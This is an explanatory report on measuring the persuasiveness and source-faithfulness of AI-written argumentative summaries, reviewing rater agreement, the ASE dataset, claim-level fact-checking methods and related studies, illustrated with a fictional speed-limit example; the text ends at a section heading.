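# How persuasive AI-written arguments are, and whether the persuasive ones are faithful to their sources

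## What persuasive, sufficient, faithful and accurate mean

Large language models are programs that learn from very large collections of text and write new text on request. When people give a model a question, a side to take and a set of studies, it can write the case for that side in a few seconds. An *argumentative text* supports a stance on a question with claims and evidence. An *argumentative summary* is an argumentative text that a person or machine writes from a given set of claims and evidence. The standard example is a debate script drawn from a research file.

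*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues) surveys experiments, made public between January 2022 and October 2025, on persuasive uses of these models in politics, marketing, public health, online shopping and charitable giving. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (Cunningham, Cross and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a less partisan use, summarising European Parliament debates for people who would not follow the debates themselves. Readers of such texts usually see only the finished product. They can tell whether it convinces them, but it is much harder for them to see whether it matches the evidence behind it, so it matters a good deal whether a convincing text is more likely to match its evidence.

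### Two summaries of one file

Suppose a city council is considering a limit of 30 km/h on residential streets where drivers may now do 50. An aide gives a language model four findings (the whole example is fictional):

1. A nearby city lowered the limit on 40 streets. Injury crashes there fell from 50 in the year before to 40 in the year after.
2. In the same year, that city built new pedestrian crossings on some of the 40 streets.
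3. In a survey of 600 residents, 55% supported a lower limit.
4. Buses on the affected streets took 4% longer.

The aide asks for a short case in favour of the lower limit, and gets two drafts.

> **Summary A.** Lower speed limits save lives. When a nearby city cut its limit to 30 km/h, injury crashes fell by half. A pedestrian struck at 30 is far more likely to survive than one struck at 50. Residents support the change. Children suffer for every month the council waits.

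> **Summary B.** The council should adopt the lower limit. In a nearby city, injury crashes on 40 streets fell from 50 to 40 a year after the limit came down, although new crossings may explain part of the fall. In a survey of 600 residents, 55% supported the change. Buses took 4% longer, a small delay that is worth accepting for fewer injuries.

Most readers might find argument A more convincing than argument B, even though anyone who compares both with the source can see that B follows it more closely.

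### Seeming convincing and changing minds

"Convincing" can refer to two measurements. *Perceived persuasiveness* is how convincing readers say a text is, by rating it on a scale or choosing between texts. *Persuasive effect* is the change in belief or behaviour that a text or conversation causes, which researchers measure against a control group.

The two measures can give quite different results for the same pair of texts. If researchers show both summaries to 100 readers and ask which is more convincing, perhaps 80 choose A. Suppose the researchers instead randomly assign 300 people so that 100 read A, 100 read B, and 100 read something about an unrelated subject. Everyone then rates their support for the lower limit from 0 to 100, and the groups average 58, 57 and 52. The control group shows where opinion would have stood without either summary, so the effect of A is 6 points and the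 effect of B is 5. Most readers find A more convincing, but it changes opinion only slightly more than B does. Some of the readers who chose A already agreed with it, so their support had little room to rise. Others may rate A lower because they find the line about children manipulative, but still end up more worried than before.

Noels and colleagues treat persuasion as a deliberate attempt to move someone's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour in a chosen direction. They accept only studies that record how people respond, so a count of emotional words in a text does not qualify. They separate direct outcomes, such as a change in belief, from proxies, such as perceived persuasiveness. Many studies rely on perceived persuasiveness because it is easy to collect, while experiments on belief change need random assignment and many more people.

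When researchers compare dozens of texts, they often use the *Bradley–Terry model* to turn readers' pairwise choices into scores. The model gives each text a positive strength *s* and sets the probability that a reader prefers text *i* to text *j* at *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ). If 80 readers in 100 choose A over B, A's strength is four times B's. Researchers fit the strengths to all the choices at once, so they can rank even texts that nobody compared directly. They can also replace human readers with a *model judge*, a language model that rates texts or chooses between them. Its ratings and choices are at best an estimate of perceived persuasiveness, since no person's belief has had the chance to change.

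### Faithful to the file, true of the world

*Faithfulness* is whether the sources the writer used support the claims in the text. *Factual accuracy* is whether those claims are true, whatever the sources contain. Cunningham and colleagues note that faithfulness is also called "factual consistency", which makes it easy to confuse with factual accuracy.

Summary A is unfaithful to the file in two ways. "Fell by half" misstates a figure from the file, since a drop from 50 to 40 is a fifth. The sentence about pedestrians' chances of survival has no basis in the file. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, call the first kind of error an *intrinsic hallucination*, which misrepresents material from the source, and the second an *extrinsic hallucination*, which adds material from elsewhere.

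The survival sentence happens to be true. Maynez and colleagues call this *factual hallucination*. In a real example they give, a model summarizing a news article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London gave the year of the election as 2016. The year is correct, but nothing in the article supports it.

A claim can also be faithful to its source but false. Suppose a clerk in the nearby city mistyped the second crash count as 40 when the true figure was 48. Summary B repeats the 40 in its file, so checking B against the file won't reveal the error.

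| | The file supports the claim | The file does not support it |
|---|---|---|
| **True of the world** | 55% of surveyed residents supported the change | Pedestrians more often survive a collision at 30 km/h |
| **False** | Crashes fell to 40 (the clerk's error) | Crashes fell by half |

Maynez and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no consensus on whether a good summary may contain claims from the top right corner, which are true but not in the source. They would allow such claims when they improve the summary, because human writers also bring in background knowledge. This rule seems reasonable for a news digest, but it is riskier for advocacy. An aide who has to defend each sentence in front of the council can trace B's claims to the file in a minute, but has to investigate each outside addition separately to find out whether it is true.

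A text can also mislead by leaving things out. *Coverage* is how much of the sources' important content a text includes. If A said "by a fifth" instead of "by half" and dropped the sentence on survival, its remaining account of the crashes would agree with the file, but readers still wouldn't learn about the new crossings or the slower buses. Cunningham and colleagues test for this problem formally by representing a debate as a network of arguments that attack or support proposals. Each proposal starts at a strength of 0.5, which attacks lower and support raises. The test is whether a proposal that faced net opposition in the debate still faces it in the summary. In their illustration, one summary drops both attacks on a proposal, so the proposal flips from net opposition to net support. A neutral report of a debate should pass this test, but the test is too strict for a text that openly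 argues one side. Even then, a reader could fairly expect to hear about the crossings, because they bear directly on whether the main piece of evidence is any good.

*Information density* is the number of fact-checkable claims in a message or conversation. It is easy to mistake for accuracy. B has at least four such claims in three sentences, and the count would be the same if they were all false.

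### Sufficiency and the other parts of a good argument

None of the four findings includes the conclusion that the council should lower the limit. The model had to add that conclusion, as the writer of any argumentative summary must. A faithfulness check cannot determine whether it is a good inference from the findings.

Argumentation theorists call an argument *sufficient* if its premises, meaning its reasons and evidence, together give enough support to make the conclusion rational to draw. *Assessing the Sufficiency of Arguments through Conclusion Generation* (Gurcke, Alshomary and Wachsmuth, 2021) points out that how much support is enough depends partly on how general the conclusion is. One city's crash count over two years might justify a trial on a few streets, but it falls far short of justifying "lower limits save lives", especially when the crossings offer another explanation. The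 paper gives a real example of the same weakness, a student essay that calls for more public spending on prevention and health education. Expert annotators marked the argument insufficient, probably because it relies on a single anti-smoking campaign in Turkey.

Sufficiency is one part of a larger scheme. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, surveyed theories from Aristotle onwards and arranged their criteria into a taxonomy with three main branches:

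- *Cogency* is the logical branch. An argument is cogent if its premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient for it.
- *Effectiveness* is the rhetorical branch. Argumentation is effective if it persuades its audience, or strengthens agreement that the audience already felt. Credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriate style and good arrangement all feed into it.
- *Reasonableness* concerns the wider dispute. Argumentation is reasonable if it helps to resolve the issue in a way that the audience can accept.

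Acceptability, relevance and sufficiency each have a "local" version, which applies to the premises of a single argument, and a "global" version, which applies to the whole text's contribution to the debate.

| | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| **Acceptability** | Is each premise worth believing? | Does the audience accept these arguments as fit to consider, and the way the author puts them? |
| **Relevance** | Does each premise count for or against the conclusion? | Does the text help people reach a final view on the issue? |
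| **Sufficiency** | Do the premises together make the conclusion rational to draw? | Does the text answer the objections one could expect? |

*Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) gives the same definitions, so the scheme is still current. In the speed limit example, B has some global sufficiency because it includes the objection that buses would be slower and a reply to it. A includes no objections, and its strength is its emotional appeal.

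Acceptability is a weaker standard than truth. Theorists adopted it because often no one in an argument can tell whether a premise is true. The council has every reason to believe an official crash count, so the clerk's 40 is an acceptable premise even though it is false. The wording given to raters also matters. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*, Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024) gave expert raters a definition based on what one may rationally think true, and gave novices a plainer version that only required that a reason could be true. Many doubtful premises would meet the novices' definition but not the experts'.

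*Logical coherence* is a separate property, which an argument has when its steps follow from one another without contradiction. B is coherent throughout, even though its evidence comes from only one city.

The word "sufficiency" has a second meaning in this literature. *Which Side Are You On?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as whether a text can persuade readers to accept its stance, which is effectiveness in the taxonomy. Summary A could easily be more "sufficient" in this sense and less sufficient in the theorists' sense. The paper's dataset includes AI-written debate scripts along with the claims and evidence that went into them. Finding that its "sufficient" texts persuade people would show very little about whether good reasoning persuades, because the label already measures persuasiveness. The paper also uses "faithfulness" as the name of a task in which annotators looked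 for factual errors, so it helps to check what the annotators had to do before interpreting the dataset's labels.

### How far raters agree

Most of these qualities have no instrument other than people who read texts and label them. *Inter-annotator agreement* is the extent to which independent raters give the same label. Raw percentages flatter the raters, because two people who label at random will sometimes coincide. The usual correction for two raters is Cohen's kappa:

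kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

"Observed" is the share of items on which the raters agree, and "expected" is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 when the raters agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Suppose two raters check 100 sentences against their sources, and each marks 90 as supported and 10 as unsupported. Both call the same 85 supported and the same 5 unsupported, so they agree on 90. By chance they would both say "supported" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both say "unsupported" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so expected agreement is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If each rater had used the two labels equally often, the same 90% agreement would have given (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. So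 when faults are rare, raters can agree on nearly everything and still get a middling kappa, because kappa depends largely on whether they find the same few faults. A common rule of thumb calls values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, but no evidence supports these conventional cut-offs.

Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement. It equals 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement). It can be used with more than two raters, with missing labels, and with ordered scales, where a 1 against a 3 is a larger disagreement than a 2 against a 3.

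Low agreement among raters means different things for different qualities. If they disagree about whether the file supports "fell by half", at least one of them has probably made a mistake, but raters who disagree about whether A is convincing may all be accurately reporting their own reactions.

### Whether the qualities go together

A council member who has one of these summaries rarely has the file as well. If convincing texts are usually faithful, trusting the more convincing text is a decent habit, and a writer who distorts the evidence becomes less persuasive. If the two qualities are unrelated, the habit doesn't protect readers from distortion. If more convincing texts tend to be less faithful, the habit does harm, because every process that selects what readers like best (an editor's choice, a campaign's test of rival messages, the training of a model on readers' ratings) also selects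 for distortion, even when nobody intends it. Persuasive text is easier to misuse in the last two cases than in the first.

Theory doesn't settle which of these holds. Wachsmuth and colleagues expect some connection, because sound reasoning has counted as one means of persuasion since Aristotle. They also repeat the philosopher Chaïm Perelman's old question of whether a strong argument is one that persuades its audience or one that ought to. But a writer who is free to invent can make every argument an honest writer can, and others too, so invention can only help unless readers notice it or an opponent exposes it. The answer depends on how often that happens, which experiments can measure.

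The answer may also depend on whether one compares models or instructions. A newer model could be more persuasive and more accurate than an older one, even if each becomes less accurate when its user tells it to persuade harder. Much of the strongest evidence comes from conversations with chatbots, where researchers checked whether claims were true. It would take further argument to apply those results to whether a written summary is faithful to its source file.

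## Readers' ratings of AI-written summaries of evidence

The simplest way to find out whether convincing summaries are also faithful is to show people many of them and ask about both qualities. *Which Side Are You On?*, by Li and colleagues, does something close to this. Its Argument Summarisation and Evaluation dataset (ASE) covers a debater's preparation from the search for evidence to a verdict on the finished script. The models that wrote the scripts date from 2023 or earlier, so ASE is out of date as a guide to the quality of AI writing, but it is still useful for seeing what happens when researchers ask readers these questions. The readers gave opinions about written texts, so the results concern perceived persuasiveness.

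### From 31 topics to 2,232 scripts

ASE covers 31 debate topics, such as whether to prohibit flag burning and whether routine child vaccinations should be mandatory. Li and colleagues took the topics, and the main claims on each side, from an older collection of short arguments called ArgKP. Gurjar, Goyal and Chandrasekharan argue in *ArgCMV* that the 2021 version of that collection doesn't represent real human conversation well. They offer instead about 12,000 arguments from online debates on about 3,000 topics. ASE's range is narrow, and Li and colleagues had only three topics left for testing after setting others aside for training and tuning.

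The first task was evidence detection. People collected 1,881 snippets from news sites, forums and existing datasets that looked likely to support one of the claims. At least four annotators then judged whether each snippet was relevant to its claim and whether it supported the claim, and the majority decided. Some snippets were paired with more than one claim, so there were 2,002 relevant pairings, and 1,456 of them counted as evidence. Agreement between annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.69.

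Annotators next judged convincingness. They saw two pieces of evidence for the same claim and chose which one they would use in a conversation if they could use only one. Over 6,034 such pairs, two annotators who had judged the same example agreed 54.9% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen at random. ChatGPT broke ties between the human votes, and an optimisation program then turned the choices, including contradictory ones, into a ranking for each claim. ASE's "most convincing evidence" therefore depends on judgments that people barely agreed on.

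Six models wrote the scripts: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and GPT-3 from OpenAI, Bard from Google, and two small open models, Alpaca and Vicuna. The study excluded three others because they repeated their input or reduced it to a single sentence. Each remaining model argued both sides of 31 topics under six conditions, which varied how much evidence it received for each claim (the best piece, the best two, or all of it) and whether human annotators or a trained model had picked that evidence. This produced 2,232 scripts (31 × 2 × 6 × 6). The prompt told the models to select the appropriate evidence, so they were expected to leave some out, and none of ASE's rating scales measures coverage.

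Finally, people judged the scripts in three ways:

- They rated eight qualities on a scale up to 5. "Helpful" meant that the script followed the user's intention and helped them prepare for the debate. "Faithful" meant that it expressed what the source material meant and added nothing unfounded.
- They ranked the scripts by preference.
- They marked each script for factual errors, for sufficiency (here in the sense of persuasiveness) and for logical coherence, and showed where the errors were.

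Most of the annotators came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, in this case about $0.20 an item. Li and colleagues discarded the work of anyone who failed a fifth of the hidden test questions or whose agreement with the other annotators was unusually low. The second rule removes careless workers but also people who honestly disagreed, so it probably raises the agreement figures.

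The paper's sample rating form is a bigger worry because it shows the topic and the scripts but not the evidence. If annotators worked from that form alone, they were rating the scripts' faithfulness to evidence they could not see.

### What the raters agreed on

Agreement varied widely by question. Kappa was 0.897 for sufficiency and 0.493 for factual errors, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.247 for the preference rankings. Li and colleagues report no figure for logical coherence, although they conclude that judging the logic of a text is hard.

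The gap between the kappas for persuasiveness (0.897) and factual errors (0.493) is large, and the rarity of errors cannot explain it, because unpersuasive scripts were also rare. The published results imply that about 12.5% of the test scripts were unpersuasive and about 8.7% contained a factual error. If individual raters used the labels at those rates, a second rater would agree about 91% of the time when the first marked a script as unpersuasive, but about 54% of the time when the first marked a factual error.

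Under the generous assumptions that every error mark was correct, all errors were equally hard to spot, and raters searched independently, 54% is also the share of faulty scripts that any one rater catches. Two raters together would catch about 79%. They would catch fewer if some errors are harder to see than others, which seems likely. So if one reader checks a script alone and notices nothing wrong, that is weak evidence that the script is faithful to its sources.

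Raters find it much harder to agree on errors than on persuasiveness, partly because checking for errors takes more work. They can judge a script's persuasiveness by reading the script alone, but to check it they must also read the evidence. ASE has an average of 23 claim-evidence pairs for each side of each topic, which is a lot of reading for a payment of 20 cents. *ConQRet* (2024), a benchmark for arguments written from retrieved documents, gives this burden as the reason detailed human annotation is infeasible at scale.

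Some cases also have no clear answer. Li and colleagues print a script against flag burning that refers to "the opinions of justices like Warren". They call "justices like" a hallucination because the evidence they matched to that claim mentions only Warren. But another snippet in the same file cites Rehnquist, another Supreme Court justice who opposed flag burning, so a careful rater could defend calling the phrase either faithful or unfaithful. A strict rater might object instead to the script's closing warning of "societal discord", which no snippet mentions. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) argues that evaluators should identify ambiguous summaries like this before they judge faithfulness.

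Annotators marked that script as sufficient, so at least one text in ASE was persuasive enough for them even though it was, by their own account, factually wrong.

The near-perfect agreement on sufficiency is also somewhat suspect, because the standard was low and about seven in eight scripts met it. Some of those that failed may have been obviously bad. Bard sometimes argued both sides when asked for one, and one sample script against mandatory vaccination runs on into an invented conversation that makes the case for vaccines. When the same project asked people to rank the scripts, which requires finer distinctions, alpha fell to 0.247, meaning that raters mostly disagreed about which scripts were better.

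### Software that learns from the marks

Li and colleagues also trained language models to reproduce the human ratings, hoping to replace some of the raters' work. Accuracy alone is a bad way to score these models. If 25 of 288 summaries contain errors, a model that approves every summary is right 91% of the time but catches none of the errors.

The *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) avoids this problem. For a checker that looks for faulty scripts, let TP be the number of faulty scripts it flags, FN the faulty ones it misses, FP the sound ones it flags by mistake, and TN the sound ones it passes. Then:

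MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The result is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one whose answers have no relation to the truth and −1 for one that is always wrong. For a checker that approves everything, the formula gives 0/0, which researchers count as 0.

The best checker for factual errors was Flan-T5 with 3 billion parameters, a small model by today's standards. Its published scores fit a test set of 288 scripts with 25 faulty ones, although Li and colleagues give the size of the test set elsewhere as 216. It flagged 3 of the 25 and raised no false alarms:

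MCC = (3 × 263 − 0 × 22) / √(3 × 25 × 263 × 285) ≈ 0.33

The model caught 12% of the faulty scripts. A script that passed its check still had a 7.7% chance of being faulty, compared with 8.7% for an unchecked script. The other three models approved every script and scored 0.

The best MCC for sufficiency was 0.29. The figures are consistent with a checker that caught 7 of 36 insufficient scripts and wrongly flagged 5 good ones. The score was low even though the human labels were much more consistent here, so noisy labels were apparently not the main obstacle. The small models and the shortage of bad examples seem to have mattered more. Later methods for checking a text against its sources do not depend on these labels.

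### Are the more helpful models more faithful?

Li and colleagues publish each model's average rating on the eight qualities, which allows a rough first check of whether models rated higher on one quality are also rated higher on others. "Helpful" is the rating closest to overall usefulness in a debate, so we check whether the models people found more helpful were also the ones they found more faithful.

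*Spearman's rho* measures how similar two rankings are. For each model, take the difference *d* between its two ranks and square it:

| Model | Helpful | Rank | Faithful | Rank | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.639 | 1 | 4.944 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.510 | 2 | 4.632 | 2 | 0 |
| Alpaca | 4.396 | 3 | 4.594 | 3 | 0 |
| Vicuna | 4.390 | 4 | 4.505 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-3 | 4.372 | 5 | 4.514 | 5 | 0 |
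| Bard | 4.340 | 6 | 4.531 | 4 | 4 |

With *n* = 6 models and squared differences that add up to 8:

rho = 1 − (6 × 8) / (6 × (6² − 1)) = 1 − 48/210 ≈ 0.77

This rank correlation is very weak evidence of a relationship, for several reasons, although it looks strong. Identical rankings would give 1 and unrelated ones about 0.

Six models are too few to rule out a chance correlation. Of the 720 ways to order six models, 37 give a rho of 0.77 or more, so a random ordering would reach that about 5% of the time (10% if equally strong negative correlations count too). Most of the agreement comes from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, at the top of the table. Without them, rho for the remaining four models is 0.2.

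The scores are also close together and near the maximum of 5. All 48 averages, for six models and eight qualities, lie between 4.20 and 4.98. On Faithful, less than 0.03 of a point separates Bard, GPT-3 and Vicuna, so small changes in a few raters' scores could reorder them. It is also unclear how these averages arose, because the described procedure has annotators use each score from 1 to 5 only once per scenario, which would put the averages near 3.

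The same people rated Helpful and Faithful, so the ratings could show a *halo effect*, in which a rater's general impression of something influences the ratings of its separate qualities. A reader who enjoys a script might give it a 5 for Helpful and then, without opening the file, a 5 for Faithful. The two ratings would then rise and fall together even if the scripts people enjoy are no more faithful than the rest. ASE's ratings look a lot like this. GPT-4 came first on all eight qualities, including Harmless. Ranking the models by Redundant, which concerns overlap between the claims, gives the same order as ranking them by Helpful (rho = 1), and rho for Harmless and Helpful is 0.93. Of the seven other qualities, Faithful has the weakest relationship with Helpful.

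A halo effect could explain these ratings, but GPT-4 may also have been better at everything. Average ratings for each model cannot distinguish between the two explanations. They also compare only models, not individual scripts. Even if better models write scripts that are both more helpful and more faithful, each model's most convincing scripts could still be its least faithful.

The correlation also depends on which measure is compared with Faithful. Li and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model to convert their preference rankings into one strength score per AI model. Replacing the Helpful ratings with these scores lowers rho from 0.77 to 0.54.

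The paper contradicts itself about these numbers. Li and colleagues write that Alpaca had the worst human ratings, but in their table Alpaca never ranks below third on any quality, and Bard comes last on six of the eight. Bard also has the lowest Bradley–Terry strength. Alpaca does come last on a third measure, from *item response theory*, which treats each topic as an exam question with its own difficulty. Someone may have swapped two labels, or people may have rated Alpaca's scripts highly and then ranked them low, but the published tables don't show which.

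Li and colleagues also write that the models still fall short on qualities that require logical understanding, by which they mean Helpful and Informative. Cunningham and colleagues quote this in 2026 as a finding about AI summaries of arguments, but the ratings don't support it well. Raters weren't asked about logic on either scale. For Informative, for instance, they judged whether the claims address the topic and are general enough. The average for Helpful is also only about 0.18 of a point below the average for Faithful.

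### What the individual marks could show

ASE contains better evidence than these averages. Li and colleagues released their data, including the raw annotations, so someone could compare the marks script by script.

The obvious first step is to sort the scripts into a two-by-two table by whether they are sufficient and whether they contain a factual error. If the test-set rates hold across all 2,088 scripts the paper lists for this task, about 181 contain an error and 261 are insufficient. If the two faults were unrelated, about 23 scripts would have both, and the count would usually fall between 14 and 31. A count of 45 would suggest that errors make a script less convincing or that careless scripts are bad in every way, while a count of 5 would suggest that embellishment makes a script more convincing. The true margin of error is wider, because the 36 scripts for each side of a topic share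 the same claims and are not independent.

A few refinements would make the comparison much more informative:

- Compare scripts only with others by the same model, on the same topic and side. This removes the possibility that GPT-4 is simply better at everything.
- Take the sufficiency mark from one rater and the error mark from another. One person's general impression of a script then cannot produce both marks.
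- Use the marked locations to separate errors that distort the evidence from those that add something new. The two might well have different effects on readers.
- Allow for noise in the labels. If the kappas stand in for reliability, a true correlation of 0.30 between the two faults would show up as about 0.30 × √(0.897 × 0.493) ≈ 0.20.

If persuasive writing makes errors harder to notice, raters will still miss more errors in the persuasive scripts, and those scripts will seem more accurate than they are. Using two raters does not help, because the same prose can make both less careful. Someone would have to recheck a sample against the evidence, sentence by sentence.

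### Older scales for reasoning and facts

Three years before ASE appeared, Gurcke and colleagues studied sufficiency in the logical sense and tried to turn the definition into a test. They reasoned that if an argument's premises support its conclusion, a language model should be able to work out the conclusion from the premises alone.

The researchers used 1,029 arguments from student essays, of which experts had judged 681 sufficient and 348 insufficient. They hid each conclusion and had one model write a replacement. A second model then judged whether the argument was sufficient, given various combinations of the premises, the original conclusion and the replacement. They scored the second model with macro F1, which ranges from 0 to 1, is higher when the model finds more members of each class with fewer false alarms, and gives both classes equal weight.

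| What the second model saw | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Premises and original conclusion | 0.885 |
| Premises and generated conclusion | 0.878 |
| Premises only | 0.875 |
| Original conclusion only | 0.553 |

The best version of the model did as well as human annotators, who scored about 0.883. But the model did almost as well without seeing any conclusion. Nobody can judge whether premises support a conclusion without knowing the conclusion, so the model must have been doing something else. Gurcke and colleagues suspect that it learned to recognise good premises, because students who write good premises also tend to draw sound conclusions. They say that researchers can hardly use the available data to study sufficiency as theorists define it.

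A second difficulty is that almost any set of premises supports some conclusion, so a model's success in finding one is weak evidence about the conclusion the writer chose. For 29 of 50 insufficient arguments, the model wrote a conclusion that the premises did support, by changing the subject or how general the claim was. One student argued from a ban in Sri Lanka's capital that banning smoking in public places would greatly discourage smoking. The model concluded that the restrictions had brought Sri Lanka a lot of benefits. Gurcke and colleagues count this as picking the wrong target, but the narrower claim arguably fits the evidence better.

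Saha and Srihari (2023) tested ArgU, a program that turns a few given phrases into a short argument for a chosen side, using a chosen pattern of reasoning such as an appeal to authority. Two expert evaluators rated 50 arguments from each of four versions of the program, giving each argument separate 1-to-5 scores for fact faithfulness and logical coherence. They lowered the fact faithfulness score if the argument ignored a given phrase or added outside facts, so that score combined coverage with faithfulness. The logical coherence score reflected how sensible the reasoning was overall.

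| Version of ArgU | Fact faithfulness | Logical coherence | Argued the requested side |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, side and pattern set | 3.89 | 4.01 | 78% |
| Two steps, side and pattern set | 3.88 | 4.06 | 80% |
| Only the side set | 3.85 | 3.98 | 84% |
| Only the pattern set | 3.81 | 4.17 | 65% |

The version with the lowest score for facts had the highest score for logic. This is weak evidence against a strong halo effect and against the idea that all good qualities go together, because the fact scores differ by only 0.08 of a point and there are only four versions. The last column shows that the version with the most sensible arguments argued the wrong side about a third of the time, so coherence did not depend on arguing the assigned side.

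The "facts" here are also just phrases for the argument to use. Given "mandatory death sentence" and "human rights around the world", ArgU wrote that a mandatory death sentence violates human rights when asked to oppose the death penalty, and that it doesn't when asked to defend it. Both sentences can score well because the scale measures whether an argument uses the phrases it was given, and can't show whether any evidence supports its claims.

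### Ratings since 2025

More recent human ratings of argumentative summaries have mostly left out persuasion. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), whose team overlaps with ASE's, used an extended version of the same dataset to build *Arg-LLaDA*, a model that revises its own summaries. The model drafts a summary, a checker looks for unsupported or redundant sentences, and the model blanks them out and rewrites them. They call a passage "sufficient" when it is consistent with the given claims and evidence and repeats nothing. This third meaning of the word is much closer to faithfulness than to persuasion. People rated the summaries for coverage, faithfulness and conciseness, and Arg-LLaDA beat the systems it was compared with by up to 5%. The conference version, *Arg-LLaDA* (2026), uses the same three scales.

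In *Argument Summarization and its Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models*, Altemeyer, Eger and colleagues (2025) gave raters a narrower, more concrete task than rating "faithfulness". Four experienced annotators compared sets of AI-written summary points with reference sets, counting how many reference points each AI-written set covered and how many distinct points it made. The annotators' scores matched fairly well.

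| Who rated | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, ASE | Whether a script can persuade (yes or no) | kappa 0.90 |
| Li and colleagues, ASE | Whether it has factual errors (yes or no) | kappa 0.49 |
| Li and colleagues, ASE | Order of preference | alpha 0.25 |
| Gurcke and colleagues | Whether premises suffice for a conclusion (1 to 5) | alpha 0.23 to 0.43 |
| Saha and Srihari | Fact faithfulness (1 to 5) | kappa 0.68 |
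| Saha and Srihari | Logical coherence (1 to 5) | kappa 0.71 |
| Altemeyer and colleagues | Coverage (a count) | correlation 0.70 |
| Altemeyer and colleagues | Redundancy (a count) | correlation 0.72 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Whether one sentence supports or attacks another | kappa 0.30 to 0.54 |

These statistics are not strictly comparable, and a 5-point scale gives people more room to disagree than a yes-or-no question. Still, the table suggests that low agreement on facts is avoidable. Saha and Srihari's two experts, who compared a short argument with at most a handful of phrases, agreed much more than ASE's crowd did. Agreement on reasoning is harder to reach. Cunningham and colleagues' three coders had expertise in EU politics, but they often disagreed on whether one sentence from a parliamentary debate supported another, attacked it or did neither.

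Asking raters to mark errors has another weakness, because they cannot mark what a summary leaves out. *ARC* (2025) tested whether AI summaries of long documents, including Canadian legal opinions, covered the important arguments. Missing facts were the main source of error for every model. On the legal opinions, the best models scored about 0.7 for coverage, while human-written summaries scored about 0.98. Model judges produced these scores, and legal summaries are supposed to be neutral, so the result may not carry over to debate scripts. If it does, raters using a form like ASE's would miss the most common fault.

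In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (2026), two trained annotators checked 400 English texts that models had written to be persuasive. They judged whether each text was faithful to the facts it was supposed to convey, whether it was persuasive, and whether it followed the instructions for how to persuade. On the criteria that concern persuasion, 97.7% of the judgements were positive. The figure was lower when judgements of faithfulness were included, so the texts met the persuasion criteria more often than they were faithful to the facts. But because nearly every text passed as persuasive, these yes-or-no judgements cannot show whether the *more* persuasive texts were less faithful. That would require a finer measure of persuasiveness, and ASE's rankings show how little raters may agree on one.

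## Checking a text against its sources

Looking for errors in a whole script at once is hard, and two people who try it often mark different ones. Most researchers therefore break the job into small pieces. The standard procedure has four steps:

1. Split the text into single claims.
2. For each claim, find the passage in the sources that bears on it.
3. Decide whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or is silent on it.
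4. Divide the number of supported claims by the number of all claims.

Summary A, the more emotional of the two speed-limit drafts, makes about six claims. The file supports the claims that a nearby city lowered its limit and that residents support the change. It contradicts the claim that crashes fell by half. It has no evidence for or against the other three claims, that lower limits save lives, that pedestrians more often survive at 30 km/h, and that children suffer while the council waits. The supported share is 2/6, or 33%. Another checker could get 40% by treating the line about children as rhetoric rather than a claim, or 17% by objecting that support from 55% of people in one survey doesn't show that "residents" support the change.

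In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) had human readers check 130 AI-written summaries of 26 new novels. GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims, and 14 people who had already read the books judged whether each claim was faithful to the book. Checking the five summaries of one book took about 11 hours and cost $200. The readers marked 91% of the claims as faithful for the most faithful model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, and 69% for the least faithful.

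### Where each step fails

Splitting a text into claims is the most dependable step. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two people checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 texts. They found one claim that misstated the text, 13 that a reader could not understand out of context, and three that the model had missed.

But an argument also depends on the links between its claims, and splitting the text can lose them. If a draft says that crashes fell *because* the limit came down, the claims "the limit came down" and "crashes fell" can both pass even though nothing in the sources supports "because". Kim and colleagues reduced this risk by telling GPT-4 to keep each claim's time, place and cause where possible. Splitting a true sentence into five small facts also makes a false claim elsewhere a smaller share of the total.

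Checking a claim by finding the passage that supports it works when the claim rests on one passage. One of Kim and colleagues' annotators said that a broad claim could need 20 or 30 quotations. The researchers also had models check 723 of the claims. The models did better with the whole book, or with five passages picked by a search program, than with the short quotations the annotators had chosen. Even the best setup had an F1 of only 0.58 for unfaithful claims. Current models handle long documents much better, but a claim such as "most towns saw fewer crashes" still has no single supporting passage, so a checker has to go through every town and count.

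Claims are hardest to judge when the source only partly supports them. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) uses a checking prompt that has a model sort bad claims into those the text contradicts and those it cannot verify, with no label for partial support. Kim and colleagues included such a label, and their annotators applied it to between 7% and 17% of claims, depending on the model that wrote them. Counting partial support as support raises the share of supported claims in GPT-4's summaries from 78% to 94%.

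The final division gives every claim equal weight. If a summary makes ten claims and misstates only the crash figure, it scores 90%, although the whole argument may depend on that figure.

### Five findings out of ten

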